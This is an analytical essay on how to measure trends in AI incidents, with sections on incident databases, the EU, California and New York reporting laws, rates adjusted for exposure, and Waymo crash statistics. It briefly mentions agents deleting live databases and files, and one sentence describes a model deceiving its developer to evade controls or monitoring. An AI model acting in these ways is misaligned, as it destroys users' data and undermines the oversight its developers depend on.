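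At a conference in January, OECD (2026) reported that the number of AI incidents was rising but had remained stable relative to all AI-related news events. This suggests that growing coverage of AI could account for much of the increase. But the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is in use. For example, if the number of AI-guided robots grew tenfold while incidents and AI news both doubled, the ratio of incidents to news would stay the same even though recorded incidents per robot had fallen by 80%.

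People who see a chart of rising incident counts will seldom adjust for how widely AI is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that, without a lot of work to add usage data, incident reports will probably lead people to believe that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is becoming more common.

### What companies have to report by law

Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps left by news coverage, but the new AI laws cover few workplace accidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of laws requiring AI-specific incident reports only in the EU, California and New York.

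| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Workplace accidents it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Near misses, minor injuries, any accident with a system not classed as high-risk |
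| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Nearly all robot accidents, most files lost to agents |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Injury or death after theft or loss of control of a model, catastrophic harm, some dangerous deception of the developer | Accidents with ordinary vision models, deleted databases, outages |
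| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | The same kinds of incident as in California | The same accidents as in California |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2025, and Article 73 was originally due to follow a year later. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will have little practical effect on factories until those rules apply. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

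The dropped carton would probably fall outside all four. Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products or if employers use it for purposes such as managing workers. A model that chooses grip points normally meets neither condition. A model that detects people and stops a driverless forklift is much more likely to count as a safety component. If it failed to detect someone and that person died, Article 73 would require a report within 10 days. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

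Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not require companies to report near misses, even when they involve a high-risk system. If a forklift controlled by such a system stopped just short of a worker because a colleague hit the emergency button, the company would not have to report it. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but no widely adopted system does so for AI.

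The laws on powerful models would cover few of the office and software failures described earlier. Neither the Replit deletion nor the false tip to the Philadelphia police injured anyone, for example. SB 53 does cover one kind of event before any harm occurs, when a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. That clause excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. An early version of the RAISE Act would have set a higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopted SB 53's definition.

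These reports also go to authorities that have no duty to publish them, so the laws could add almost nothing to the public databases even if they work as intended.

### The case for keeping them

McGregor's argument for incident databases comes from aviation, where investigators and airlines archive failures so that others can avoid them. When McGregor began, AI had no such record, and companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Even an incomplete database can help prevent this. If one report clearly describes how an agent followed a folder link into live files, another company can check its own clean-up scripts.

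Databases can also give early warning of a new kind of harm. According to McGregor, the Guardian used the AI Incident Database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". Databases can detect this kind of fraud more easily because many victims speak publicly and the scams are easy to recognise as AI. A fault in a warehouse robot's perception would be harder to detect, especially if staff at each site blamed a different mechanical part.

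Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so many AI harms go unreported, even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound on most of them. This is persuasive for chatbots and deepfakes, which involve AI by definition, but doubtful for factory deaths. If two of the four deaths found in the AI Incident Database did not involve AI, four is not a safe minimum for deaths caused by AI, though the true number could still be higher than four.

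McGregor acknowledges that companies and governments were meant to contribute their own cases, but after eight years they mostly don't. McGregor now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but other companies, workers and researchers would learn nothing from those cases.

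McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, since officials already have experience sharing data about software vulnerabilities. If reporting started there, it would cover an attacker who hijacked a company's agent, but not an agent that deleted files by mistake or a robot that dropped a carton. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents, including accidents and hazards, and seeks to create a path to federal reporting.

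The OECD plans to add court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and direct submissions to its monitor. For workplace accidents, this might help more than searching the news better, because labour inspectors already visit the sites of serious injuries and can demand records that journalists never see.

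## When incident counts can show a trend

An incident database can grow because AI causes harm more often per use, because more people use AI, or because more of its failures become public. To tell these causes apart, an analyst needs to know how AI use and reporting changed over the same period, but nobody has measured either for most workplaces.

### What goes into a count

Let E be exposure, h the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and s the share of those events that reach the records. The number of reports, R, is then

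R = E × h × s

Suppose a country's camera-guided robots run for 10 million hours a year and cause 5 injuries per million hours. If the records include one injury in ten, they will contain 5 reports. They would also contain 5 reports if the robots were ten times as dangerous and the records included only one injury in a hundred.

Dividing one year's equation by another's gives the change in harm per unit of exposure:

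h₂/h₁ = (R₂/R₁) ÷ (E₂/E₁ × s₂/s₁)

If reports double while use triples, and the share of incidents that get reported stays the same, harm per use falls by a third, because 2 ÷ 3 is about 0.67. The table shows how much this result depends on the share reported, with reports doubling and use tripling in every row.

| Share of events recorded | Harm per use | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in both years | Falls by a third | Doubles |
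| Rises from 10% to 15% | Falls by 56% | Rises by a third |
| Falls from 10% to 5% | Rises by a third | Quadruples |

In the top row, each use has become safer, but twice as many people get hurt. A company could truthfully quote the first result, and a trade union could truthfully quote the second.

A trend is easier to estimate than a rate, because the share of events that get reported cancels out if it stays constant. If a database captures 2% of events in each of two years, the percentage change in its count matches the percentage change in events, even if nobody knows the 2% figure. Mengesha and colleagues favour trends over totals for this reason. But the method depends on stable reporting, and news coverage often isn't stable. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026), a paper on merging aviation accident records, cites research showing that news attention per fatal air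 accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as such accidents became rarer. A database built from news reports could easily have understated that decline.

The equation also assumes that each report describes one real event, so analysts have to remove duplicates and general articles first.

### Are AI accidents rising?

People who say that AI accidents are rising usually cite the AI Incident Database. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, puts the 2023 total at 149. Recorded incidents therefore rose by 55% in one year and 143% in two. These totals are provisional because the database's editors keep adding cases to past years.

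*The Watchtower Imperative* interprets the rising incident count as a sign of a widening gap between the pace of deployment and the capacity to make AI safe. The gap may be widening, but the count can't show this without a measure of deployment.

How editors search for incidents also affects the counts. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 lists 148, or 37% more. At least 15 of those came from a deliberate search for older and local reports of AI-generated media in Kosovo. Without those 15, the increase would be 23%, though the earlier batch may contain similar clusters. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

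Much of the growth does not involve accidents in the ordinary sense. When a fraudster clones a voice, for example, the software usually works as intended. According to MIT, systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents, and the share of deliberate incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

The share of incidents that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness, which is closer to the failures that matter in a factory, fell over the same period. The number of these incidents may still have risen, because the database's annual total has grown at least 3.6-fold from fewer than 100 in 2021. The number would have fallen only if the share had dropped by more than 72%.

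Only 18 of the 148 entries in the latest roundup concern robots, vehicles and other systems in the physical world. At least 16 of these incidents happened outside factories, warehouses and mines, mostly on public roads. The total could therefore double without any additional factory injuries.

A survey of companies avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on journalists. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents at their own organisations. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% reported at least one. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. That suggests incidents increased at the affected organisations, but the share in neither group, which presumably includes those with more than five, also fell, from 28% to 21%. The survey did not adjust for how much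 more AI these organisations were using, and it left out China.

Recorded AI incidents are clearly rising, then, but the count can't show whether accidents with AI at work are.

### Comparing incidents with use

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the measure of use that incident counts lack. They built one index of incidents and one of use for the most advanced AI models. For each index, they set every data series to 1 in 2023 and averaged them.

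The incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on topics such as banned accounts and harmful content. The use index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which has twice the weight of each other measure.

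From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew 3.77-fold and use grew 19.26-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell to about 20% of its 2023 level. When Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each data series in turn, it still fell to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When they left out two series at a time, it fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception relied on company figures that were mostly missing for 2023.

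These checks show that no single series drives the result, but they can't detect a bias that affects most of the series. The ratio of reports to use measures h × s, not h alone. If the share of incidents reported had also dropped to a fifth, harm per use would not have changed. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting in the AI Incident Database is growing as individual failures become too ordinary to attract coverage, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

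Other biases work in the opposite direction. Companies that invest more in detecting misuse find more of it, and their figures include attempts they stopped, which count as incidents even if nobody was harmed. The true decline could therefore be steeper.

The choice of denominator also matters. Newer models often process far more text to answer the same question, so the amount of text processed can overstate growth in use. Spending can understate it, because a dollar buys more use as prices fall. Counting messages ignores differences in risk, even though a message asking for a recipe carries much less risk than one that sends an agent into a company's live database.

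The only comparison that uses incidents and activity from the same company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content-moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the two fell by about 12%. The combined index fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection may explain some of the difference, but the size of the improvement remains very uncertain.

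Trout and colleagues describe their result as directional, based on only three annual data points and a weak measure of incidents. The result doesn't account for severity, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The index has little bearing on robots, because it measures the use of chatbots and similar models, and its lawsuit data exclude cases about autonomous vehicles.

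### A method that allows for no answer

Mengesha and colleagues propose a more cautious procedure. An analyst writes a precise question, then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

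The two trends together place the question in one of four categories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure rising | Harm per unit of exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

To allow for error, the analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, u. An estimate of 100 with a factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between 50 and 200. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges and calculates how often each category results. If the direction of either trend is doubtful, "unclassifiable" gets a higher probability.

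Mengesha and colleagues apply this to conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They estimate that these failures rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought such help tripled from 4 million to 12 million. This gives a 59% probability of "mitigating", 32% of "unclassifiable" and 10% of "escalating". They do not classify the trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies because nobody knows how many attacks fail.

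The analyst chooses the uncertainty factors by judgement, so the percentages look more exact than they are. But the procedure makes those choices visible, so a critic can rerun the calculation with different factors.

Driverless mine trucks make a useful test. A study could count how many people who work in mines with driverless haul trucks were injured or killed by one in 2022, and compare that with the count for 2026.

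The best measure of exposure would be the hours people spend working near the trucks, but no worldwide figure exists, so we have to use the number of trucks instead. That number rose about 3.3-fold, from about 1,070 in 2022 to more than 3,500 in 2026. The two figures come from different sources, which may not count the same sizes of truck, and some mines have also removed people from the trucks' routes. An uncertainty factor of 2 for each year therefore seems reasonable. With that uncertainty, the increase in exposure is between 1.2-fold and 8.7-fold, so exposure very probably rose.

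No public source counts how many people driverless trucks injure worldwide each year. The review of Western Australian incidents ends in May 2021, and mining companies publish rates and percentages for their own sites. The manufacturers' safety staff could perhaps give a range, but they have an interest in the answer. Without a measure of harm, the question cannot be classified on present evidence, even though driverless trucks are among the best-documented autonomous machines at work.

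### How little a small count can show

Suppose mining companies did publish the figures, and they showed 4 injuries in 2022 and 8 in 2026. With 3.3 times the exposure, injuries per unit of exposure would have fallen by 39%. That fall could easily be chance, even though it looks like a clear case of "mitigating".

When events happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. A statistician can use the observed number to calculate which long-run averages are compatible with it.

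| Events observed | Compatible averages (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |
| 64 | 49 to 82 |
| 400 | 362 to 441 |

The intervals for 4 and 8 injuries overlap heavily. A direct comparison of the two counts is compatible with anything from an 84% fall in injuries per unit of exposure to an almost threefold rise. With 400 and 800 injuries, the same 39% fall would be well established.

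A count of zero deaths can be misleading because the true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is r deaths per hour, the probability of no deaths in T hours is e^(−rT). This drops to 5% when rT is about 3, so a record of no deaths rules out rates above 3/T with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10 million hours without a death, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per million hours.

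For people who work 2,000 hours a year, that limit of 0.3 deaths per million hours equals 60 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. The US average in 2023 was roughly 3.5 per 100,000, based on 5,283 work deaths. A machine about 17 times as deadly to the people around it as the average US job would still have a 5% chance of causing no deaths in 10 million hours. Showing with the same confidence that a machine was no deadlier than average would take about 170 million hours without a death.

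The table gives an upper limit of 3.7 for zero events instead of 3 because its intervals exclude 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three excludes 5% at the top only. Kolomiiets uses the stricter version. A check of 60 randomly chosen merges of aviation records found no errors, and the paper concludes that the error rate could still be as high as 6.0%, compared with 5% under the rule of three.

A single death is also weak evidence of the underlying rate, because one death in 10 million hours is compatible with any rate from about 0.003 to 0.56 per million hours. The difference between a company with one death and a competitor with none may be luck.

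The real uncertainty is often wider than these intervals, because accidents with the same software tend to cluster. The 16 dated cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones happened on only four days, so statistically they are closer to four events than to 16.

### Injuries per robot

For factory robots, the most widely used denominator comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association that estimates how many industrial robots operate in each country. Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in US employers' reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Around 2019, near the middle of that period, the federation estimated that the United States had roughly 300,000 robots, which gives a rate of about 3.2 accidents per 100,000 robots a year.

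However, the accident count and the robot count do not cover the same machines or workplaces. Mobile robots were involved in 23 of the accidents, and the federation counts them separately from industrial robots. That leaves 54 accidents, or just under 7 a year. The injury reports also cover only about half of US workers. If they cover half of the robots too, the rate is 4.5 accidents per 100,000 robots a year. The share of robots covered may be lower, because the reports mostly leave out some states, including Michigan, which has many car plants. If they cover only a third of the robots, the rate is about 6.8.

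Chance adds less uncertainty than these choices do. With 54 accidents, the middle estimate of 4.5 has a 95% interval of 3.4 to 5.9.

The number of robots is itself an estimate. The federation works mainly from sales and assumes that a robot stays in service for 12 years, so its estimate will be too low for a country where factories keep robots longer. A robot count also doesn't show how often people are at risk. A fenced robot can run all week with nobody near it, while another of the same model jams every hour and someone has to go in. The number of times people enter a cell would measure exposure much better, but no national source collects it.

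Dividing the count by the number of robots can still correct a misleading impression. Layne counted 19 robot-related deaths in the United States from 1992 to 2004 and 22 from 2005 to 2017, which looks like a slight increase. If the average number of robots doubled between the two periods, deaths per robot fell by 42%, though with so few deaths the data are compatible with anything from a 70% fall to a 13% rise. The decline in Ohio's insurance claims would also be steeper per robot if the state's factories added robots over those years.

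None of these rates applies to AI in particular, because the robot totals, like the injury records, don't identify learned components.

### Driverless cars, where both numbers exist

The data on driverless cars come much closer to what the equation requires. US operators have to report crashes to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, so the share of crashes reported depends less on journalists. Waymo also publishes its mileage.

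Mengesha and colleagues used these reports to examine the whole US industry. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but they estimate that mileage rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. They put the probability that the trend is "mitigating" at 91%.

Mileage is the less reliable part of this calculation because most companies don't publish theirs. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up Waymo's total using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and took the average. With the higher share, the industry drove about 137 million miles in 2025 and had 7.5 crashes per million. With the lower share, the rate was about 4.4. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the fall is more certain than its size. The comparison also assumes that companies reported the same kinds of crash in both years.

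Waymo's latest figures cover about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. Three months and about 50 million miles earlier, Waymo (2026) had reported reductions of 94% and 82%, so the advantage over human drivers stayed about the same.

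The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo says it had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. A count of 3 is compatible with an average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, and even 85% would be a large benefit.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles that people would typically report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. That is close to Waymo's own result, although the IIHS also had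 to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

Waymo's crash rate in the study rests on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles. At the human rate there would have been about 203 crashes, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the study compares a few dozen Waymo crashes with millions of human ones, but this objection is weak because 64 crashes are enough to detect such a large difference.

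A better objection is that the result depends much more on which crashes the researchers counted than on the sample size. Companies have to report minor bumps that human drivers seldom report, so the researchers read 736 reports on automated vehicles from several companies and judged that only 22% described crashes a reasonable person would report to the police. If Waymo's driverless cars accounted for the same share of all 736 reports as of the ones the researchers kept, they had about 300 reported crashes, or 6 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 4.06. Some filter is necessary, because it would be unfair to compare every minor bump with only the more serious human crashes.

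Waymo's cars and human drivers also use different roads. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo's cars would compare less favorably with a sober, attentive driver.

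Waymo's advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its crash rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. As the company expands, its overall rate could therefore change just because the share of miles driven in each city changes. A fair test of whether the software is improving would compare crash rates on the same kinds of road in the same cities over time.

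Crash rates also leave out some of the danger to people who work on the road. The three Waymo cars that drove into a closed section of Route 101 in November 2026 hit nobody, so their miles counted toward the crash rate but the incident did not.
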